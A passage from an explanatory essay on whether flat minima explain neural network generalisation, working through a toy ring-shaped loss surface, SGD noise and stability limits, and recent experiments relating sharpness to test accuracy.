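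The learning coefficient of singular learning theory generalises this count. If a valley has k steep directions and the loss rises quadratically in each, the coefficient is k/2. With 1,000 examples, this gives 500 for the memorising network and at most 58 for the rule. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼ instead of ½. The coefficient can be lower still at a singularity, for example where two valleys cross. According to the post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the theory's central claim is that such singularities determine how well a model generalises, and that more complex singularities correspond to simpler functions.

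The Mexican-hat ring is a smooth curve without singularities, so its coefficient stays at ½ all the way round.

A reply in the discussion of the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that singular learning theory answers the problems with basins. According to the reply, the expected loss over all possible data is what ultimately matters, and the training loss and its second derivatives only estimate the expected loss and its second derivatives. The post *Simple versus Short* also stresses that the learning coefficient depends on the data distribution in models such as neural networks.

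The expected loss does distinguish the two rules. If y = x1, the expected loss is (w1² − 1)² + w2⁴, which rises quadratically from (1, 0) in one direction and as a fourth power in the other, so the coefficient is ½ + ¼ = ¾. If y is the average of the inputs, the loss rises quadratically in both directions and the coefficient is 1. But we need to know the rule to compute either coefficient. Even then, curvature alone can fail to distinguish the rules, because the trace of the Hessian of the expected loss is 8 at every point of the ring under both.

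*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* criticises singular learning theory but credits it with correcting a "largely-defunct" story in which Hessian eigenvalues completely control learning. This seems fair, since the memorising network shows why the number of steep directions can be more informative than their steepness, although neither measure distinguishes the minima on the ring.

Volume can distinguish between the ring's minima if we compare functions instead of points. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good functions take up more of weight space. On the ring, about 20% of the minima give x1 more than 90% of the weight in the prediction, and another 20% do the same for x2. Only about 6% give x1 between 45% and 55%. A random point on the ring is therefore more likely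 to rely mostly on one input than to average the two evenly, whereas adaptive sharpness favours even averaging. The point is also as likely to rely on the wrong input as on the right one.

### Weakness instead of flatness

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Michael Timothy Bennett proposes replacing flatness altogether. Bennett argues that if one can multiply the curvature of any minimum by a hundred without changing a prediction, curvature cannot be the cause of generalisation. The paper proposes that the cause is weakness, roughly the number of possibilities that a learned function leaves open. Weakness depends on what a network does and not on its weights, so rewriting the weights without changing the function can't change it.

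The formal definition comes from earlier papers. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) starts from a vocabulary, which is a finite set of basic facts. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together, and its completions are all the statements that contain it. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of its completions, so a weak hypothesis is no more specific than it needs to be.

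Bennett proves, by counting tasks, that if all tasks are equally probable, the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases is the most likely to fit new ones. Suppose there are 10 possible decisions outside the known cases, so that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of them could turn out to be correct. A hypothesis that permits 6 of the decisions is compatible with 2⁶ = 64 of these sets, and one that permits 5 is compatible with only 2⁵ = 32.

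In an experiment on binary addition, a program was given some of the 16 sums in a small addition table. With 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis generalised in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the figures were 11% and 10%.

These results concern hypotheses that can allow more than one output for an input, but each function on the ring gives exactly one prediction per input. If the vocabulary records exact predictions, the functions all permit the same number of input-output pairs, so they are equally weak as well as equally flat.

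A coarser vocabulary can break the tie between some minima, but not between the best and the worst. Swapping the two inputs turns the function at (1, 0), which predicts x1, into the function at (0, 1), which predicts x2, and leaves the training example (1, 1) unchanged. Any vocabulary that treats the two inputs alike therefore gives both functions the same weakness, even though their test losses are 0 and 2 if y = x1. The vocabulary would have to treat x1 differently from x2 from the start to favour the right function.

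Weakness therefore depends on the vocabulary, though not on the weights. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, makes a similar complaint about simplicity, proving that with a rich enough vocabulary every behaviour has an equally short description. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that other criteria can do better on particular tasks. The assumption that all tasks are equally probable is a claim about the world, like the assumption that true rules are sparse, but it seems less plausible for images or text.

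Bennett's argument against flatness also has a gap, because rewriting the weights can change which function training finds, even though it does not affect the test loss of a given function. This happened when gradient descent trained the squares of the ring's weights instead of the weights themselves. The geometry of weight space was clearly a cause in that case, though curvature was not.

The first of the 2026 paper's two kinds of evidence from trained networks is that the difference in accuracy between batch sizes on MNIST shrinks from 1.6 percentage points with 2,000 training examples to 0.02 with 60,000. Bennett concludes from this that flatness is only a confounder. But any preference among solutions matters less when more data leave fewer solutions to choose from. On the ring, the starting weights alone determine which solution training finds after one example, but they have no effect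 after an example with x1 ≠ x2.

Second, Bennett compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. The rank correlation between weakness and generalisation was 0.374 on MNIST and 0.384 on Fashion-MNIST. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but each accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rank. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.226 with generalisation on MNIST. If the sign has its usual meaning, sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as the flatness account predicts, although Bennett counts this result against flatness.

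### Information from outside the training loss

Some definitions explicitly require more than the training loss. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) builds on relative flatness, which splits a network into a part that computes features and a final part that uses them. The theory links relative flatness to generalisation when the training data are representative and the labels are robust to small changes in the features. For a single output, the measure is the squared length of the final part's weights times the trace of the Hessian for those weights. If we treat w1x1 and w2x2 as the ring model's features, the measure is 1 × 2 = 2 at every minimum. The example (1, 1) is not representative because it includes no case where the inputs differ, so the theory does not guarantee a link between relative flatness and generalisation here.

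No measure based on more unlabelled inputs can rank the minima correctly under both rules, because the same inputs occur under both. The extra inputs would still show that the minima give different predictions. On the input (1, −1), the prediction is 1 at (1, 0), 0 at the diagonal and −1 at (0, 1).

A single label for (1, −1) would show which rule is correct, because the label is 1 if y = x1 and 0 if y is the average of x1 and x2. But a measure that uses this label is an estimate of the test loss, and it no longer explains why training found a good solution without the label. The alternative is to assume something about the rule in advance. Using adaptive sharpness with the original axes amounts to assuming that both inputs matter equally, and using volume amounts to assuming that one matters much more than the other. The training loss treats the two inputs identically, so it provides no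 basis for favouring x1 over x2. The starting weights (0.3, 0.1) do differ between the inputs, but they are part of the training run, not the loss surface.

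## What decides where training ends when the minima are equally flat?

On the Mexican-hat ring, the starting weights determine where gradient descent ends, but noise in the training steps can override their effect. Neither effect requires any difference in flatness. The mechanisms that theorists use to explain why SGD reaches flat minima mostly depend on curvature, so they cannot explain why it would end at one point on the ring rather than another. Other effects of noise can make some points more likely than others, and in some models they lead SGD to sharp minima.

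### The starting direction

Gradient descent on the Mexican-hat surface keeps the ratio of w1 to w2 exactly fixed, whatever the step size, because the gradient is always a multiple of w. A very large step can carry the weights through the origin, but the opposite side of the ring gives the same functions. Weight decay also keeps the ratio fixed, and so does momentum if training starts from rest, because both only add multiples of w.

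With a uniformly random starting direction, the test loss under y = x1 varies widely around its average of 0.75. About 20% of runs end below 0.02, and about 36% do worse than always predicting zero. The average also depends on how we draw the starting weights. If they are independent Gaussians, the average test loss is 0.31 when w1 typically starts three times as large as w2, and 1.31 when w2 typically starts three times as large as w1.

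*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), which studies models closely related to this one, distinguishes the scale of the starting weights from their shape, meaning their relative sizes. Only the shape matters on the round ring, but the scale matters too once the ring is stretched. Suppose the training input is (1, ½), the label is 1 and the true rule is y = x1. Gradient descent with small steps then gives:

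| Starting weights | Final weights | Trace of the Hessian | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.82, 0.81) | 6.7 | 0.54 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.98, 0.31) | 7.8 | 0.01 |

The smaller start leads to a sharper minimum with a much lower test loss. The weight on the larger input grows faster, and a small start gives it more time to outgrow the other weight. This helps here only because the larger input is also the one that matters.

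### Step-size limits

Gradient descent with step size η is stable at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is within the limit of 2/η. The ring's minima are equally flat, so they all meet this limit or all exceed it. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) derive a stricter limit for SGD at interpolating solutions. Near such a solution, the gradient noise grows with the loss and is strongest in the directions of high curvature. They measure this with an alignment factor μ, which is 1 if the noise is exactly proportional to the loss and to the curvature in each direction.

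Let F be the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If μ is at least μ0, an SGD step with batches of B examples multiplies the average loss by at least η²μ0F²/B. The minimum can therefore be stable only if

F ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ0).

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, F hardly depended on network size and was sometimes close to this limit. They also trained networks with gradient descent until the networks had nearly converged to a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD with the same step size. The loss grew exponentially, and the networks reached a region of high loss in about ten steps. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a related upper limit of 2/η on the trace of the Hessian. This fits the step-size limit of about 0.09 for the two ReLU networks with a trace of 22.3.

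SGD and gradient descent are identical on the original ring because it has only one training example. They differ on the model with four weights and two training examples, whose minima form two rings. Gradient descent can settle at any of these minima if the step size η is below 0.5. SGD with one example per step can settle at any of them if η is below 0.25, which matches the bound of Wu and colleagues. At η = 0.3, every minimum is stable for gradient descent and none is stable for SGD.

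Equally flat minima can differ in stability under SGD, because the curvature can vary between examples. Suppose two equally likely examples have the losses (1 + cos²θ)L and (1 − cos²θ)L, which average to L, where L is the Mexican-hat loss and θ is the angle on the ring. At (0, 1), both examples have a curvature of 8, so SGD can settle there if the step size η is below 0.25. At (1, 0), one example has a curvature of 16 and the other has none, so η must be below 0.125. With a step size of 0.2, SGD can therefore settle at (0, 1), the worst minimum for y = x1, but not at (1, 0), the best.

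These two losses are artificial, but the effect is more general. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) calls this variation between examples non-uniformity and argues that SGD tends to reach more uniform minima than gradient descent. In one run it describes, switching from gradient descent to SGD moved the weights to a different global minimum with a slightly lower test error. Non-uniformity affects the alignment factor in Wu and colleagues' bound, so two minima with the same Hessian can have different limits.

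### Drift under label noise

Plain SGD stops at any interpolating solution, because the gradient of every example is zero there. Label noise, which is fresh at every step, keeps the weights moving. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study label errors of σ or −σ and prove that, near the minima, the weights approximately follow gradient descent on L + λR. The strength λ is ησ²/B, and R is the sum of

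−ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η)

over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian. For small steps, R is a quarter of the trace. As η approaches the stability limit, the largest eigenvalue dominates.

The drift can improve a real network considerably. Damian and colleagues started a standard image network at a minimum that fitted all of its CIFAR-10 training data but had only 48% test accuracy. They had produced this minimum by first making the network memorise random labels. Training with randomly flipped labels then brought its test accuracy to within 1% of what ordinary SGD reached from a random start, and accuracy rose as the trace fell.

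On the ring, the eigenvalues are 8 and 0 everywhere, so R is constant and there is no drift. This also follows directly from the gradient, which a label error of e changes to 4(r² − 1 − e)w. That is still a multiple of w, so the ratio of the weights stays fixed however strong the noise is. This argument is exact, whereas the theorem requires a small λ and a start close to a global minimum, and even then guarantees only that training passes near a point where L + λR is level.

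Other theories of how noise leads to flat minima also predict no preference here:

- Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, model a valley floor along which the steepness of the walls varies. When all points on the floor have the same loss, the noise adds a term that depends only on flatness.
- In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the bias towards flat valleys grows with the difference in curvature between them.
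- In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, the relative probability of two minima with equal loss depends on the ratio of their sharpness, up to a constant factor.

If the ring is slightly stretched, the weights drift along it, but very slowly. With the training input (1, 0.99), a step size of 0.01 and label errors of ±0.5, they need about 1.1 million steps to move from w1 = 3w2 to w2 = 3w1. By comparison, gradient descent from (0.3, 0.1) reaches the valley in fewer than 100 steps. The weights drift towards the flattest minimum. When y = x1, this is the worst minimum, and the test loss rises from about 0.02 to 1.6 over those 1.1 million steps.

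### Noise that chooses without flatness

Noise can select a minimum on the round ring if its strength varies around the ring. Suppose that there are two equally likely examples with the losses

L + c·w1²/2 and L − c·w1²/2.

The two examples' losses average to exactly the Mexican-hat surface, so the minima and their flatness are unchanged. On the ring of minima, the examples have gradients of (c·w1, 0) and (−c·w1, 0). These cancel on average, but SGD uses one at a time, so it keeps moving unless w1 = 0.

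*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) provides a formula for the effect. With small steps, SGD approximately follows the slope of a corrected loss, which is the training loss plus

(η/4) × the average squared length of the batch gradients.

On the ring, this correction is (η/4)c²w1². It is lowest at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the test loss is 2 if y = x1. If the noise involves w2² instead of w1², the correction is lowest at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the test loss is zero. The average surface is the same in both cases, so predicting which minimum SGD reaches requires knowing the noise.

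We can check the formula by calculating the effect of one pass through the data directly. If the pass uses both examples once, it multiplies w1 by about (1 − ηc)(1 + ηc) = 1 − η²c², apart from changes that affect both weights equally. The correction gives the same rate of shrinkage. With η = 0.01 and c = 1, moving from w1 = 3w2 to w2 = 3w1 takes about 21,000 passes. During this move, the test loss under y = x1 rises from 0.02 to 1.62, while the trace of the Hessian at the corresponding points of the ring stays at 8.

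The formula is less reliable if SGD draws its examples independently, because it describes an average over different orders of the same examples. If similar noise with independent random signs acts on both weights, the correction is (η/4)c²(w1² + w2²), which is constant on the ring, so the formula favours no point on it. But the logarithm of w1/w2 takes a random walk, and after enough steps one weight is almost certainly much smaller than the other. SGD therefore ends up near one of the axes, at random, with a test loss close to either 0 or 2 under y = x1.

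The weights rarely return from an axis because the noise in a weight fades as that weight shrinks. If w1 is exactly zero, its gradient is zero for every example, so SGD can never change it again. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies sets of weights that SGD cannot leave, called invariant sets, and the conditions under which gradient noise attracts SGD to them. In neural networks, these sets correspond to simpler subnetworks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews related findings, including evidence that noise leads to sparser solutions and makes the result depend less on the starting weights. On the ring, a simpler solution helps only if the noise drives the right weight to zero.

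The correction depends on noise that persists at the minima. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) proves that, for a non-negative loss, every local minimum remains a local minimum under the full-batch gradient descent version of the correction. For SGD, the correction is also zero wherever the model fits each example exactly. Label errors, which no model can fit consistently, are one source of lasting noise, but they have no effect on the ring when the model has a single output.

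### Uneven label noise can lead to sharp minima

When a network has several outputs, label noise can drive SGD away from flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* proves this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. In its setting, the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. As in ReLU networks, rescaling the layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

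The paper assumes that SGD ends at the minimum with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the average squared length of the batch gradient. This follows from the corrected loss in the limit of very small steps. If the loss is half the squared error and each batch has one example, fluctuation and sharpness at a minimum are closely related:

- Sharpness is the sum, over all outputs, of the average squared gradient of that output with respect to the weights.
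- Gradient fluctuation is the same sum, but with each output's term multiplied by the variance of its label noise (if the errors in different outputs are uncorrelated).

If the noise is equally strong in every output, fluctuation is proportional to sharpness, so SGD reaches the flattest minimum. If one output has much less noise than the others, even a large gradient of that output adds little to the fluctuation. SGD can then reduce the total fluctuation by making that output very sensitive to the weights, which makes the minimum sharp.

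In one example, a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs has to copy each input to its own output. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The signal for each output passes through one weight in each layer, and the product of the two weights must be 1. When the label noise is equal in both outputs, all four weights are 1 and the sharpness is 8, the lowest possible value. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first output and 0.1 in the second, the second-layer weights become 0.84 and 8.4, and the sharpness rises to about 146.

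The theorem covers any number of layers. In a very deep network of this kind, the sharpness is roughly its minimum value times a quarter of the ratio between the two noise levels, so it has no upper limit. (The paper's approximation omits the factor of a quarter.) The sharpness that SGD reaches doesn't depend on the starting weights. Rotations of the hidden layers connect all the minima with the lowest fluctuation, so those minima are equally flat.

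The paper tested the prediction by training networks with even and uneven noise:

| Network | Uneven noise (standard deviations) | Even noise | Step size | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer linear, 2 outputs | 10 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Two-layer ReLU, 2 outputs | 3 and 0.03 | 3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Two-layer ReLU, MNIST | 10 for five classes, 1 for the other five | 10 | 0.01 | 128 |
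| Small transformer | 4 for one output, 0.04 for the others | 4 | 0.03 | 300 |

Uneven noise led to sharper solutions in every case. For the linear network, the theory predicts a sharpness of about 258 with uneven noise and 12 with even noise, and the network reached the predicted minimum when the noise was even. When the researchers switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, its sharpness stopped rising, which is good evidence that the noise was the cause. They also varied the noise imbalance in several architectures, including a recurrent network with 4 hidden units trained on labels from a network with 100. Sharpness rose with the imbalance and then levelled off. The paper attributes the plateau to the very long training that highly uneven noise would require.

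For the nonlinear networks, these tests support the direction of the effect but not its exact size. The noise was also extreme. The MNIST experiment added errors with a standard deviation of 10 to labels of 0 or 1, then converted the results into probabilities. The paper suggests that language models may face naturally uneven noise because words like "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it on real text.

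The theorem is exact under the minimal-fluctuation assumption, which is an approximation for small steps. According to the paper, the theory does not describe the path of training, and large steps might suppress the sharpening. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which SGD cycles forever instead of minimising any fixed function, so the assumption cannot hold for every kind of noise.

The result is also more about sharpness than generalisation. If the inputs vary in every direction, all the linear network's minima compute the same function, so the noise changes the sharpness but not the predictions. On the ring, where all the minima are equally flat, the noise does change the predictions.

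### Sharp minima by construction

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, used noise of the same form as in the ring example to lead SGD to sharp minima. Their average loss simplifies to

w1⁴ + 6w1²w2² + w2⁴ − w1² − (1 + a)w2²,

and each example adds or subtracts b·w1²/2. The surface has four separate minima, two on each axis. If a = 0, they are all equally flat, with a trace of 8. If a is positive, the trace is 8 − 2a at the minima on the w1 axis and 8 + 10a at those on the w2 axis. For a = 0.1, this is 7.8 and 9.

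The noise vanishes at the sharper minima, where w1 = 0, but not at the flatter ones, so SGD with a constant step size cannot settle at a flatter minimum. Ziyin and colleagues prove that for any step size below some constant, there is a noise strength b for which SGD can converge only to the sharper minima. All 2,000 simulated runs with a step size of 0.05 ended at the sharper minima, even though many had started near the flatter ones.

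The comparison is flawed because the sharper minima also have a lower training loss. For a = 0.1, the loss is about −0.30 at the sharper minima and −0.25 at the flatter ones, so a method that found the lowest loss would also reach the sharper minima. But the proof depends on where the noise vanishes, not on this difference in loss. If the noise acted on w2 instead, SGD could not come to rest at the sharper minima.

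Another of their examples shows why stability limits based on averages can mislead. Suppose the loss of an example is x·w²/2, where x is either 1 or −1.1 with equal probability. The average loss has a maximum at w = 0, so gradient descent moves away from it. With a step size of 1, each SGD step either sets w to exactly 0 or multiplies it by 2.1. The average of w grows by 5% per step, yet w is zero after ten steps in all but about one run in a thousand. The bound of Wu and colleagues concerns the average loss, which the few runs with nonzero w can dominate. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses the typical growth rate of a small deviation in a single run, and argues that this is the correct counterpart of gradient descent's stability condition.

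A similar effect appears in a tiny network that computes w2·(w1x)². The input is always 1, and the label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.001, SGD reached the valley of global minima, where the loss is 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended with both weights at zero, where the loss is 2.5.

The results of Ziyin and colleagues show that noise alone does not guarantee that SGD finds flat minima, so any proof that SGD finds them must assume something about how the noise depends on the weights. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice, so the results don't show that SGD usually ends at sharp minima in large networks.

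## How well does flatness track generalisation in trained networks?

Flatter networks generalise better only under some conditions, and in several recent experiments the sharpest networks did best on new data. Unlike minima on the Mexican-hat ring, trained networks vary widely in sharpness, sometimes by a factor of more than 100 between networks trained on the same images. Flatness could therefore explain differences in their test accuracy, which it could not do on the ring. Whether flatter networks do better seems to depend on what else differs between them, such as batch size, amount of data or regularisation.

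### Sharper networks with higher accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten networks under each of six combinations of SAM, weight decay and data augmentation (randomly rotated and cropped images). Every combination used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same data orders. Two of the sharpness measures, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, do not change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate. High values of both mean a sharp solution, despite the name "relative flatness". The table gives the averages for the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy worked out from the reported gap between training and test accuracy.

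| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

Sharpness rises with test accuracy throughout the table, the opposite of what we would expect if flatter minima generalised better. Even SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, made these networks sharper.

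Differences in confidence probably explain much of this, because confident predictions flatten the cross-entropy loss. The baseline networks had an average training loss of about 0.0001, so they typically gave the correct label a probability of about 99.99%, whereas the augmented networks had not fitted all of the training images. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a general correlation between flatness and generalisation, but it provides little evidence about which interpolating solutions generalise best.

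A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels and measured its sharpness on the original data. Its relative flatness was 47, which makes it about 100 times flatter by this measure than the best network in the table, although it had only memorised noise. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature in the last layer depends on the features and the predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so a network can be flat by this measure even when it assigns high probability to the wrong classes.

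The pattern has exceptions. With a small SAM radius of 0.0025, the CIFAR-10 networks were both flatter than the baseline (22 against 35) and slightly more accurate (73.3%). On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 was too large. Relative flatness was 4,156, but test accuracy fell to 62.9% and training accuracy was only about 65%.

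Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex or tightly constrained the learned function is. Their clearest case is a small network that separates two concentric circles of points. As they moved the circles closer together, the solutions became sharper, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. In the ring, by contrast, test loss varies while sharpness stays the same. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of complexity and that the causal relationship remains unresolved.

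### Training networks to be sharp

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reach a more favourable conclusion by intervening on flatness directly. They subtracted a multiple of relative flatness, a measure that increases with sharpness, from the training loss, so that training rewarded sharpness. This tests whether flatness affects generalisation, and sharpness varied enough for the test, changing by a factor of more than 1,000 in one experiment.

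| | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images, sharpness rewarded throughout | about 60% | about 38% |
| Best accuracy | about 78% | about 43% |
| Relative flatness just before the reward was removed | 2,210 | 22,213 |
| Relative flatness at the end | 1.9 | 313 |

When the researchers removed the reward partway through training, accuracy on held-out images rose sharply to the normal level. They saw similar delays in small language models.

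This shows that one way of making networks sharp does harm, but "necessary" is too strong. A very sharp network that gets 60% of images right, when guessing would get 10%, has still generalised. The reward also interferes with learning in general. Han and colleagues explain that it works only while the network is uncertain, whereas cross-entropy pushes the network towards certainty. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, which helped the recovery. In the other team's experiment, the augmented networks in the previous table had the highest test accuracy, with relative flatness in the thousands. The two teams' values may not be strictly comparable, but these networks were over 140 times sharper than the baseline in the same experiment.

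The paper's own theorem points to confidence again. It concerns neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out evenly. Han and colleagues prove that collapse leads to low relative flatness, with a bound of roughly

λ²k³M⁴ · e^(−λM²k/(k−1)),

where k is the number of classes, M is the distance of each class from the centre, and λ is the scale of the last layer's weights. For k = 10 and M = 1, doubling λ from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from about 1.5 to 0.00009 without changing any predicted class.

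Encouraging flatness also affects generalisation much less than discouraging it does. Han and colleagues note that rewarding flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that SGD already favours them. They also stress that their theory requires representative training data as well as flatness.

### Basin volume and the amount of data

The volume hypothesis says that good solutions take up far more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any method that lowers the training loss will find them. Fan and colleagues test this by measuring how far they can move from a solution in each of 500 random directions before the training loss exceeds 0.1. They scale the directions to the size of the weights in each layer and estimate the volume from the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance and n is the number of weights.

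The MNIST network in these experiments has about 235,000 weights, so increasing every distance by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10 to the power 1,016. The longest of the 500 distances therefore dominates the estimate. The estimate also misses any part of the basin that cannot be reached in a straight line from the solution.

One test adds wrongly labelled examples to the training data. A network that fits both these and the original examples is still a solution for the originals, but it generalises badly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, such solutions usually had much smaller volumes than those found by ordinary training, even when the added examples numbered only about 3% of the originals. This fits the hypothesis well. Fan and colleagues also cite experiments on small versions of MNIST in which randomly guessed weights that happened to fit the data generalised about as well as trained ones.

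The results are much worse for flatness as an explanation of generalisation when correctly labelled data is added. A network trained on 60 MNIST images had a test accuracy of 67.5%, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, so both are solutions on the same loss surface, where the network with the lower test accuracy has the larger basin. The same happened on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 19.7% and 52.8%. The finding held for a loss threshold of 0.01, for convolutional networks, and for training with SGD or SAM.

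These experiments bear on the claim that every flattest minimum generalises. They cannot strictly refute it, because nobody knows whether training found the flattest solution for the 60 images. But the flattest solutions it did find generalised poorly, and there were sharper solutions that generalised much better. The better network had learned from 59,940 more labels, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods. That is no defence of the claim, because the claim covers all of the flattest solutions, however they were found.

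According to Fan and colleagues, more data helps because it shrinks the bad basins faster than the good ones. For the MNIST network, the longest distance they could move fell in proportion to the number of examples to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened it by about a third. But in modular arithmetic and a task with points in a spiral, training sometimes found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data, although the differences were comparable to those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together take up more space than a few large ones. This may be right, but it makes the volume hypothesis harder to test, because measuring one basin no longer shows how likely training is to end in that kind of solution.

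### Delayed generalisation

In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises, so we can check whether flatness changes at the same time as test accuracy. Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. The network's relative flatness measure stayed high while it memorised, then dropped sharply around when it began to generalise.

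Fan and colleagues found the opposite using a different measure of flatness, basin volume. Their network had one hidden layer and learned arithmetic modulo 97 from a third of the possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the basin shrank steadily, so the network became sharper by this measure.

The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the networks differ and relative flatness here concerns only the last layer, whereas basin volume involves all the weights. But for flatness to explain delayed generalisation, someone has to say in advance which kind of flatness matters. Timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because many properties of a network change when it starts to generalise.

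### Training that stalls in flat regions

In *Flatland*, a conference paper by Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), the flattest networks had learned almost nothing. *Flatland* measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and shows that sharpness has a lowest possible value. The loss averages the squared errors over K outputs, one for each class. A bias in the last layer adds directly to one output, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is always 2/K. The largest eigenvalue cannot be below any diagonal entry of the Hessian, so sharpness is at least 2/K everywhere, or 0.2 for ten classes.

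The researchers trained networks on 5,000 images with gradient descent, using a method that chooses nearly the largest step size at which training still converges. Some runs reached a sharpness of exactly 2/K within about 100 steps and then stalled, with an accuracy no better than guessing. With ten classes, the training loss was stuck at about 0.09, which is the loss of a network that predicts 0.1 for every class, since (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09. The gradients in the hidden layers had become tiny, so most of the remaining learning happened in the biases of the last layer.

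In other runs, the sharpness stayed slightly above 2/K, and these runs often reached low training loss and high test accuracy. Gradient descent tends to hold the sharpness near 2 divided by the step size, so a step size of K pushes it down to its minimum, 2/K. Galli and colleagues turned failed runs into successful ones by keeping the step size below K.

The experiments show that very low curvature can mean that a network has stopped learning, and that networks with almost the same sharpness can perform very differently. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (MCML, 2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, summarises the result as "The flattest solution is not necessarily the best one." But the stalled networks were not solutions, because they had not fitted the training data. Their Hessians also had negative eigenvalues, so they were at saddle points rather than minima.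 The experiments therefore do not test the correlation among interpolating solutions or the claim about the flattest ones.

### Earlier experiments

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) gave the strongest early evidence that training can reach bad minima. They trained networks on randomly labelled images, then switched to the correct labels. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

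| Second stage of training | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD mostly stayed near the bad start. It moved 0.21 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. This resembles the ring, where the starting weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches.

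The experiment gives less clear evidence about flatness, because Liu and colleagues did not measure it. The bad minima may well have been sharp. Momentum makes the effective step about ten times longer, which could force the weights out of a sharp minimum, so even the recovery fits the flatness account. The later recovery that Damian and colleagues found under label noise fits it too.

In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label start with nine image networks. All nine again reached 100% training accuracy but lost test accuracy on CIFAR-10, falling from 86.7% to 80.9% for DenseNet and from 86.7% to 49.3% for ConvMixer. The paper attributes the drop to high frequencies in the starting function, rapid wiggles that training leaves in place once the network fits the data.

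In a separate experiment, small networks fitted curves through eight points. Some starting weights led to smooth curves and others to rough ones. The table gives the average trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, over 20 curves.

| Activation function | Smooth fits | Rough fits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31,111 | 134,213 |
| Gaussian | 59,447 | 40,479 |

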